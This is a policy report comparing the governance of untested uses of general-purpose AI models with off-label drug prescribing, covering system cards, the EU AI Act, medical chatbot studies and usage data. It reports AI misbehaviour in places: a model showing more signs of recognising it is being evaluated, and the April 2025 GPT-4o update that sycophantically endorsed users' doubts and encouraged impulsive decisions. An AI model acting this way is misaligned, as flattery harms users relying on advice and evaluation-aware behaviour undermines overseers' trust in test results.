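# Governing Untested Uses of General-Purpose AI Models

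## How models come to be used for things their developers never tested

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers sell these models for almost any kind of work and test them before release, often at length, but they cannot test every use that customers will find. People therefore rely on the models for many tasks on which the developers gathered no evidence.

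Governing untested uses of AI models means settling who may decide on them, who monitors the results, and who pays when one causes harm. Medicine has had to settle the same questions for drugs. A doctor may prescribe an approved drug for an illness the regulator never considered, and a large body of law has developed around that freedom. This is probably the closest precedent for AI, and this report compares the AI rules with it point by point.

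Three invented cases illustrate how people come to use models in untested ways. A recruiter with forty applications for one job pastes the CVs into the general chat assistant her employer pays for and asks for the best five. A hospital buys a tool for summarising patients' records, which a software company built on the same model, and after a few weeks the doctors start asking it which diagnosis might fit. A patient at home, dizzy from his blood-pressure pills, asks the chat assistant whether he can safely halve the dose.

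These people could each put a language model to a new use by typing one sentence, because a model will produce some answer to nearly any request. None of them did anything strange, installed a new feature or signed a new contract.

### From developer to user

The hospital's tool involves the most parties. Suppose it is built on GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls the model "our go-to model for everyday work" and offers it through its own products and an API, which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive the reply.

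OpenAI, the developer, knows what went into the model's training and how it did on its tests. It can retain the model, restrict it or withdraw it, and it decides which requests the model will refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents a single model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Customers cannot remove these safeguards. A developer mostly cannot see what happens to an answer after it leaves. OpenAI's computers receive the hospital's text, often under a contract that limits how long the company may keep it, but no one tells OpenAI whether the patient got better.

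The software company is the downstream provider, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model. It picks the model, writes the instructions sent with every request, connects the patient records and designs the screen the doctors see. It knows what it meant the tool to do, but its knowledge of the model is limited to what OpenAI chooses to tell it and what it learns from its own trials.

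The hospital comes next. It is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It chooses which staff get the tool and for which patients, and it has records of patient outcomes, which the two companies lack. The hospital could compare the tool's suggested diagnoses with later test results and count the errors, but it may not know that neither company ever did so. OpenAI may not know that anyone is using the tool for diagnosis. The doctors, who are the users in this case, can at least judge each suggestion against their own training.

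The recruiter's chain is shorter. OpenAI makes both the model and the chat assistant, so there is no separate company in between to consider how the assistant might be used in hiring. Her employer is the deployer, if it knows what she is doing. The patient's chain is shorter still, because there is no professional or institution between him and the developer. Any protection he gets has to come from the developer or from his own caution.

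Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run. Once a model is downloaded, its developer loses most control over it. The developer cannot monitor how the copies are used, update them or recall them, and a downstream provider can remove the safeguards.

### What a developer tests before release

Developers publish most of what they say about testing in a system card, a report released with a new model. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, begins with the training data and OpenAI's internal use of the models. It then turns to three dangers that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in each. The next sections cover the safeguards and the threats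 they are meant to stop. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the later sections, on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions), the model's general behaviour, its alignment with what its makers want, and how well people can monitor its reasoning.

Those headings name dangers and kinds of conduct, and the testing behind such headings can be serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one exercise from Anthropic's card of the same month, in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task with Claude Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing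 the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could design this trial because it had decided beforehand which danger worried it. Developers do not plan in this way for a use like a recruiter pasting in forty CVs.

Developers do test some ordinary uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a chapter on health, which covers simulated conversations about mental health and HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI scores against criteria from doctors. Another chapter covers tests for hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, on cases that users had flagged. The patient with dizziness is therefore using the model in a way that is closer to what developers test than the recruiter is, but a good average score across many health conversations doesn't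 show how well the model handles questions about his pill and dose.

There is a decent argument for having developers test for dangerous capabilities and leaving specific uses to the organisations that adopt the model. Help with a weapon is dangerous whoever asks for it, and only the developer can test for it properly before release. Whether a model ranks warehouse applicants fairly depends on the job, the applicants and the wording of the request, which the developer doesn't know in advance. But hospitals and employers may assume the developer has tested their use too, and they seldom have the skills or budget to run a trial.

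Test results are also an imperfect guide to real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two new models, showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to grow more misleading over time. If a model behaves differently when tested, its scores are less reliable even for the uses its developer tested.

### How a drug gets its label

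In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works for a stated condition. The company usually begins with a small trial, typically in 20 to 100 people, to find out what doses they can tolerate. A second round, in up to several hundred patients, looks for signs of benefit and narrows down the dose. The third round commonly enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Since 1962, the law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. If the FDA's reviewers are satisfied with the data, the agency approves the drug for that condition.

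When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the drug's label, which is a long document. The label covers what the drug is for, which patients it suits, how much to give and by what route, who should not take it, and the known risks. European regulators approve a similar document, the summary of product characteristics.

The FDA approved gabapentin in 1993 as an add-on treatment for certain epileptic seizures, and in 2002 for the pain that can linger after shingles. Doctors also prescribe it for other kinds of nerve pain and for anxiety, neither of which is on the American label. Using an approved drug for a condition, patient group, dose or route that its label does not cover is called off-label use, and it is legal and common. The FDA controls what companies may sell and claim, but leaves the treatment of individual patients to their doctors. A company that wants to add a new use to the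 label has to gather evidence for it and apply again.

The comparison between AI and off-label drugs is weakest on regulatory approval. A drug prescribed off-label has at least one use that a regulator examined and approved, but a general-purpose model usually has none. No authority approved GPT-6.2 Sol for summarising records, let alone for diagnosis, so the hospital's doctors have no label to go beyond. Taken literally, "off-label" would cover either every use of the model or none.

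Testing a model for one use reveals less about its other uses than a drug's approved uses reveal about its unapproved ones. A doctor who prescribes gabapentin for anxiety already knows from its approved uses the range of safe doses, that it causes drowsiness, and that people with weak kidneys need less. This knowledge carries over because the drug acts on the body in much the same way whichever illness the doctor is treating. Some of what developers learn also carries over, since a model that invents facts in one setting will probably invent them in another. But its error rate depends heavily on the task, and a low rate on health questions is poor evidence of a low rate on tasks involving CVs. AI products also change faster than drugs. OpenAI's September and November cards are 75 days apart and each is for a new model, whereas gabapentin is the same molecule it was in 1993.

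A company can close part of the gap by building a narrower product on a general model and having that product assessed as a medical device for one stated purpose. The product then has something like a drug label, though the underlying model still does not. Using the product for another purpose looks much more like off-label prescribing.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for the whole chain. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. For this report, it can be divided into three layers.

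The bottom layer is the model. Its developer, which the Act calls the provider of a general-purpose AI model, must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for large-scale risks and reduce those risks.

Models are built into AI systems, the finished products that people use. The Act bans a few of these systems and puts strict requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough. How the Act treats a system depends largely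 on its intended purpose, which is roughly what its provider says it is for.

The third layer is the deployer. An employer or hospital that uses a high-risk system has to follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. Someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes does not count as a deployer, so these duties don't apply to a patient using it at home.

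Even the strictest rules mostly don't require approval in the FDA's sense. No regulator licenses a general-purpose model before it goes on sale in Europe, and a company that sells a CV-screening system assesses it itself. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote identification of people, may need an outside check. Medical devices are the relevant exception, because the riskier ones already need an outside assessment under their own law.

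The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, chiefly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, wrongly dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Journal on 24 July.

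| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the developers' duties, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
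| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, then, the Act's rules for models are in force, but the rules closest to the recruiter and the hospital are not. The delay covers the duties of both the companies that sell the systems and those who deploy them. Most of the standards are still missing, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had come out. The hospital may have the longest wait, and even then the Act may apply only partly to its tool, because the amendment lets the Commission lift particular requirements where a product's own safety law already protects people equally well.

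The amendment also changes who supervises AI systems. National authorities supervise most of them, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems built by the same company that made the model, such as OpenAI's chat assistant. The Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), notes exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and banking. So the recruiter's assistant and the hospital's tool may have different supervisors even though they run on the same model. The AI Office can impose fines and add daily penalties until a company cooperates.

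If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the Act's rules for it start, the Act will apply to that system only once the company makes significant changes to its design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

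## What counts as an unevaluated use

A use of a general-purpose model is unevaluated if the developer gathered no evidence about it with tasks, users and settings similar to the real ones. A definition is needed because these models have no equivalent of a drug's label, which lets a pharmacist tell whether a prescription is off-label. Most of the difficulty in applying the definition is deciding how similar the tests must be to real use.

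Only the developer's evidence determines whether a use counts as evaluated. A use the developer never examined remains unevaluated even if a hospital has learned a good deal about it from its own careful trial. Similarly, a prescription can be off-label even when many published trials support it.

### Task, users, setting and stakes

A use of a model has a task, users, a setting and stakes, which correspond to the condition, patient group, route and dose on a drug's label. The task is what the model is asked to do, such as summarising a record or suggesting a diagnosis. The users include people the answer affects even if they never see the model, such as job applicants. The setting covers how an answer reaches someone, for example through a nurse who can check it or directly on their phone. Stakes are a looser match for dose. Just as a drug can be harmless in a small amount and dangerous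 in a large one, an invented date does little damage in a party invitation but a lot in a discharge letter.

A difference between the test and the use matters only if it is likely to change how often the model errs or how much harm an error does. Otherwise every use would count as unevaluated, since OpenAI never tested its model on these forty CVs for this warehouse job. Drug labels work in a similar way. A gabapentin prescription isn't off-label just because the drug was never tested on that particular patient, since the label covers a group whose members react to the drug in much the same way. Pharmacology often predicts which differences matter for a drug, such as weak kidneys in a patient taking gabapentin. There is no comparable theory for language models, so researchers mostly find out which differences matter by changing one thing and measuring again.

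Differences that look trivial can matter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) described the same asthma attack to five models, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in free text, but only 4 times when it had to pick one of four letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 25 to 0, while two Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats.

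The safety of an answer can also depend on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the safety of the answers twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the addition of a profile of what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. About one in four conversations that were scored safe without the profile were scored unsafe with it. Fitness advice went from among the safest kinds to among the riskiest when the scoring took account of users' medical conditions.

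Developers cannot avoid these problems by listing every use in advance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife, whose owners will always find a use the maker never thought of. They accept that developers can foresee a broad range of uses, and might even use AI to forecast them, but think a complete list is impossible.

### How close the evidence comes

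Evidence about a use can come from tests that resemble it closely or only loosely. A general benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers, covering many subjects. A high score shows that a model is capable, but not whether it is good at a particular job. A field test uses material from the field concerned, such as medical exam questions or written descriptions of invented patients (vignettes). The closest evidence comes from a trial in use, in which the model's intended users work with it in the real setting and for a real purpose.

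Medicine probably has more trials of AI in actual use than any other field, but it still has very few. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine up to early 2024, of which 5% used data from real patient care. Another review found 19 randomised trials with real-world data among 4,609 studies up to late 2025.

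Google ran one such trial from November 2025 to May 2026, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It offered a chatbot to American users of the Google Health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone got the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either minimal instructions or detailed ones for guiding users through the preparation step by step. The analysis covers 802 people. Of those who answered the survey afterwards, 74% of the guided group felt prepared, against 57% of the others. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated the guided conversations more comprehensive and found both versions similarly safe.

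That is good evidence for one use by one group of people. The researchers excluded anyone with a known mental health disorder, anyone pregnant and anyone with a sexually transmitted infection, and they did not measure whether patients' health improved. They also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the patients', so asking only the patients would have missed what the clinicians saw.

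### The Oxford study

The best-known measurement of how far a field test carries over to real people is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, which Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford released in 2025. A version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave complete scenarios covering ten medical conditions directly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios. But they recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, just over 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

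The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to consult one of the three models or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. Each person played a patient in a scenario that gave symptoms and some background on health and lifestyle, then had to decide what to do and name the condition they suspected.

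People using the models identified the condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The control group did at least as well, as the American Academy of Family Physicians also notes in its blog post *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The control group identified the condition more often, over 40% of the time, and Mahdi told Science News that the difference was statistically meaningful.

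The models scored 94.9% on the scenarios by themselves, but about sixty points lower on the same scenarios when people consulted them. Some of the loss came from what people typed. They gave facts a few at a time and left some out, and partial or irrelevant details easily distracted the models. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised seeking immediate help. The other wrote of a terrible headache, and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient.

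The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not include it in their final decision. Sometimes they ignored a correct suggestion.

Testing the models alone could have revealed hardly any of this, because a complete scenario already contains what a doctor would have learned by questioning the patient. Someone has already decided which facts matter and put them in order, which is a large part of the work in a clinic. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites an old outpatient study in which doctors made a diagnosis from only the referral letter and the patient's account, and it agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Drug researchers know a similar gap between how well a pill works in a controlled trial, where patients take it on schedule, and how well it works when patients forget to take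 it.

The Oxford study was not quite a trial in use either. *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, points out that the participants were pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has a strong reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or keen to hear that it is nothing. It is therefore hard to know whether real illness would make the results better or worse.

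### Newer models

The Oxford models date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Mahdi argued that more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the problem was how the models and people interacted. A newer model could still interact better, for example by asking the questions a doctor would ask.

Hua and colleagues tested for that behaviour in July 2026, in three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message and turn out to be serious. In one, a person who has been vomiting and suspects food poisoning is a diabetic who skipped an insulin injection. In 9 of the 12 pairings of case and model, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines when the vomiting patient first wrote. When the researchers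 added a short instruction to ask first and advise later, no model gave home-care advice that early, but only one of the three asked about illness or medicines at the start of the vomiting case. Each case ran once per model, from a script, so the results show a pattern but not how often it occurs. The models did correct 8 of 9 dangerous plans, such as sleeping it off, once the patient mentioned them.

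A one-paragraph instruction is an easy fix, but a company would only think of adding it after watching the model handle messages like these. The Google trial went well partly because the researchers had written detailed instructions for a single task. It also used a newer model than Oxford's, and preparing questions for a doctor is easier than deciding whether to see one.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated about one in five real health conversations high-risk. The share rose with each generation of ChatGPT's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The rise doesn't establish that the models got worse at medicine. Each conversation gets the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations have more chances to fail, and people may have brought harder questions as they came to trust the product. The scores also came from a model and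 measured risk, not injuries. Still, if better benchmark results had carried over directly to these users, the share should have fallen steadily.

### The three cases

The recruiter is still asking a general chat assistant to rank forty CVs. The hospital, encouraged by its experience with the summarising tool, now rents GPT-6.2 Sol through the API and builds a triage assistant to help decide who needs care first in its emergency department. This makes it a downstream provider as well as a deployer. The patient, who takes blood-pressure pills, has also taken a benzodiazepine (a sedative like diazepam) every night for two years, and he now asks the chat assistant how to come off it. Stopping such a drug suddenly can cause seizures, so doctors lower the dose in steps, at a pace that depends on the dose, the length of treatment and the patient's other medicines.

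| | Recruiter | Hospital | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank forty applicants | Suggest who needs care first | Plan a way off a sedative |
| Users | A recruiter, and applicants who never see the answer | Arriving patients and a nurse | One man without medical training |
| Setting | General chat assistant at work | Busy emergency department | At home, with no professional |
| Stakes | A fair chance at a job | A missed emergency | Withdrawal, possibly seizures |
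| Closest evidence | General benchmarks | Field tests | Field tests on other health questions |

All three uses are unevaluated, but to different degrees. For the recruiter, the nearest evidence is probably that the model generally reads long documents well and follows instructions. A field test would give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings, but it wouldn't show how the recruiter uses them. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates bias in a model's output from bias in the decision that follows, because people in hiring vary in how sceptical they are of the software's suggestions. A recruiter who interviews the model's top five without reading their CVs is using it differently from one who reads all forty CVs and then checks her list against the model's. An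 applicant whom the model wrongly ranked thirtieth will never find out, so the recruiter gets no sign of the error.

The hospital can find many field tests of triage, but their results are harder to interpret than they look. An earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, also in *Nature Medicine*, found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that this figure is based on four vignettes, each in sixteen variants. They ran the basic version of those four through six other models. In the original exam-style format, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the same cases were written in a patient's style and the models answered in free text, the share rose to 50%, but all the answers scored as not urgent enough advised same-day care, which the scale counted as a failure. A hospital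 could cite either number for or against the assistant, but neither measures how it would perform with the hospital's own nurses and patients.

Trials closer to real clinics often leave out the patients who make triage hard. Sivanathan and colleagues describe one with a hundred urgent-care patients, in which clinic staff had already removed the emergencies. In sixteen Kenyan clinics, a decision-support system matched local guidelines in 99% of cases but still made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly followed those recommendations 59% of the time. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result, but having a nurse read the screen is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Sivanathan and colleagues criticize triage with little or no clinician involvement, and the hospital's design is safer than that because a nurse decides. The hospital could also run the missing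 trial, at first hiding the assistant's suggestions from staff.

The patient's question is still the closest to what developers test, but he has nobody to catch a mistake. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list unsafe guidance on medicines and doses among the recurring failures they found. Answers about symptoms or managing a condition were high-risk in 33 to 48% of conversations, compared with 8 to 12% for general health information. Evidence about average health questions therefore probably overstates how safe the model is on his. A safe answer depends on his dose and his other pills, which he may not mention unless the model asks.

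### Forbidden uses, misuse, altered models and faults

A use is unevaluated if it hasn't been tested, whether or not the developer allows it. Developers publish usage policies, which are contractual lists of what customers may not do or may do only under certain conditions. An allowed use may be untested, while help with making a biological weapon is banned but is among the most heavily tested uses. The term also doesn't imply bad intent, since the recruiter, the nurse and the patient all want a good answer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety tests able to block a release focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users.

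If a company retrains a model on its own data, or strips the safeguards from an open-weight one, the developer's tests may no longer apply, even to uses they covered. Instructions written for the model are a less clear case. The hospital's instructions do not change the model's parameters, yet Hua and colleagues completely changed their models' first replies with a few lines of text. It seems best to treat such instructions as part of the use and to test the model with them.

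A model can also fail at something its developer did test. If a developer had tested record summaries with real doctors and real records, and the model later dropped an allergy from one, that would be a fault in a tested use, comparable to a side effect of a drug taken exactly as the label directs. Such a fault calls for a repair or a warning about a known task, whereas for an unevaluated use someone must first find out how often the model fails. The EU AI Act distinguishes uses by what a provider intends and what misuse it could expect, not by whether anyone has tested them.

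### How people use the models

Usage data show how much use falls outside the tests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, is the largest study of ChatGPT. Automated tools sorted 1.5 million conversations without anyone reading them. At the time, 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that about 70% of use was unrelated to work. It classes 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40% as giving the model a job such as drafting a text, and 11% as personal reflection and play. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* puts the total at more than 18 billion messages a week, so nearly nine billion of them asked for something people might act on.

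The study covers only consumer accounts. It would include the patient, but not the hospital's assistant, which reaches the model through the API, and probably not the recruiter, whose employer pays for her account. It also shows only broad categories, so "practical guidance" can mean a recipe or a plan for stopping a sedative.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its chat products rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Medical questions, emotional support and investment advice replace business letters and slide decks, so the share of advice with high personal stakes rises when surgeries and banks are most likely to be closed. Use is also becoming less concentrated. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten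 most common tasks made up 24% of traffic on Claude's website in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. A developer that tested only the ten most common tasks would therefore have covered a smaller share of use in February than in November.

OpenAI missed a common use of ChatGPT when it tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good advice. It endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

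OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of ChatGPT. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. Among the lessons, it wrote that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and that "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

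The trial with ordinary users was strong evidence in one respect, because it involved real people in the real setting. But OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and someone who wants to hear that he should quit his job tonight will like being told so. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its signals, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. A useful trial of personal advice would have to look at what happened to people after they followed the advice.

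OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give personal advice more weight in its safety work. The simulated mental-health conversations in its GPT-6 Astra system card are a field test of some of that advice, although the people in them are invented.

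## Leaving the decision to the professional who uses the product

Somebody has to decide whether to go ahead with a use the developer never tested. For off-label drug use, American law mostly leaves that decision to the doctor, who doesn't need anyone's permission.

The argument for this freedom has four premises. Regulators approve new uses more slowly than doctors learn about them. Patients differ from the people in trials. Doctors are trained to weigh whatever evidence exists. Courts and licensing boards punish doctors who choose badly. If all four are true, a doctor is better placed than a regulator to decide what a particular patient should take. The first two premises are fairly well supported, but the last two are less certain, and an AI user may have no doctor or similar professional to rely on.

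### Why labels fall behind

A drug label gains a new use only when a company applies for one, and often no company has a reason to. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) describes this problem in the case of trazodone. The FDA approved the drug for depression in 1981, but American doctors now prescribe it mostly for insomnia. Because trazodone is generic, a company that paid for an insomnia trial would share any extra sales with its competitors, and it would lose existing sales if the result were bad.

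Researchers have also historically excluded children and pregnant women from trials for safety reasons, so a doctor who never prescribed off-label would often have little to give them. Liang and Cai (2025), in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, cite an estimate that 55 to 80% of prescriptions for newborns in France may be off-label. Other patients have tried every approved treatment without success.

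These two premises apply to AI at least as strongly. OpenAI will probably never test triage with a particular hospital's nurses. A careful trial also takes so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results come out, as happened with the Oxford study of people consulting chatbots.

But slow approval only shows that some unapproved uses are good, and someone still has to work out which. Doctors used to prescribe hormone therapy to prevent heart disease in women after menopause, because observational studies had suggested that it worked. Researchers then ran a randomised trial and found that the therapy increased both heart disease and breast cancer. Doctors also gave low-dose aspirin to healthy older people for years, on the reasonable theory that it prevents clots. A trial eventually showed that it increased major bleeding and had no net benefit. Kadiyala and colleagues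 use both cases to argue for more research on untested uses.

### How well doctors weigh the evidence

The best-known American figures come from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), who used 2001 survey data on 160 commonly prescribed drugs. They classed 21% of use as off-label and found little or no scientific support for 73% of that, or about 15% of all use in the sample. Gabapentin had the highest off-label share, at 83%.

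More recent figures depend heavily on the definition of off-label. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans reported between 2016 and 2021. They found that 25% were off-label if a drug only had to be approved for any one of the patient's conditions, and about 44% if it had to be approved for the condition it was taken for. For example, when someone with depression takes trazodone only to sleep, the prescription is on-label by the first definition and off-label by the second. Blankart and Lichtenberg did not grade the evidence for each use, so their study doesn't show whether Radley's 73% has improved.

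A doctor who prescribes on weak evidence may still be using good judgement, knowing that the evidence is thin and having nothing better to offer. But this assumes that doctors know what the evidence is. Chansky, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, interviewed 70 American doctors, half of them cancer specialists and half in primary care. Of the 63 who prescribed off-label, about two-thirds had never seen unfavourable data about an off-label use. The doctors mostly learned about such uses from journals, colleagues, reference apps and conferences.

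The interviewers then showed the doctors a short report of a favourable study, with a note about an unfavourable one. When the note summarised what had gone wrong, most doctors said they would be less likely to prescribe the drug, or unlikely to prescribe it at all. A vague note that other results "may not support" the conclusion mainly annoyed and confused them. The sample was small, and what the doctors said they would do may differ from what they'd do in a busy clinic. Still, the interviews suggest that doctors can weigh evidence when they get it in a usable form, and that they often don't get it.

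The evidence on trazodone for insomnia is easy to find but hard to interpret. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for the drug in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it for insomnia, and the American College of Physicians considers the evidence insufficient, but two systematic reviews concluded that it works. Even after decades of use by millions of people, a conscientious doctor could defend either prescribing it or not.

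### Whether off-label patients come to more harm

The largest study of harm followed 46,021 patients in Quebec from 2005 to 2009 through their primary care records. Tewodros Eguale of McGill University and his colleagues compared rates of adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medicines. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, they found 19.7 events per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for labelled use, or roughly one extra event for every 1,400 months of off-label use. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated that the risk was 44% higher for off-label use.

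The excess depended on the evidence for the use. Off-label uses without strong scientific support had a rate of 21.7 and an adjusted risk 54% higher than labelled use. For off-label uses with strong support, the estimated excess was only 10%, which could have been chance, though the data are also consistent with an increase of up to 38%. So whether a use has been properly studied probably matters more to patients than whether it is on the label.

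Some confounding certainly remains, because adjustment can remove only the differences that medical records capture. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist who commented on the study, pointed out that off-label patients are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why companies left them out of trials. Frailty alone would not obviously explain why the excess of injuries shrinks when the evidence for a use is strong, unless doctors give their least-supported prescriptions to their sickest patients, which they may well do. The study also counted only injuries, not benefits, so it cannot settle whether off-label patients were better or worse off overall.

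Smaller studies don't all agree. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 230 children at an Italian hospital, where 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of labelled ones came with an adverse reaction. The risk rose steeply for children on two or three off-label drugs, but those children were probably also the sickest.

Doctors can also be careless when they prescribe a drug for its labelled use, for example by overlooking a patient's kidney problems. Blankart and Lichtenberg found that 54% of all prescriptions went to patients with some condition that made the drug inadvisable. The share was higher for labelled uses (56%) than for off-label ones (49%).

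### Professional discipline, and China's conditions

The threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence is meant to keep doctors careful, but it does little to stop a weakly supported practice that most doctors share. An American patient who sues usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of competent colleagues. That works against a doctor who does something eccentric or, in the words of one of Chansky's interviewees, is "just going rogue". But a doctor is unlikely to be disciplined for prescribing trazodone for sleep, because about 20 million off-label prescriptions a year make it ordinary practice.

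China tried to make the conditions explicit. Article 29 of its Physician Law, which the legislature passed in August 2021, allows off-label use only if four things are true:

- there is no effective or better treatment
- evidence-based medicine supports the use
- the patient gives informed consent
- the hospital has reviewed and approved it

Liang and Cai report that many hospitals keep a catalogue of off-label uses that a committee of doctors, pharmacists and lawyers has graded by strength of evidence. For a use in the catalogue, the doctor may need approval only from the pharmacy and medical affairs departments. Other uses also go to the hospital's committees on drugs, medical quality and ethics. The hospital weighs the evidence once, so doctors don't have to do so for every patient.

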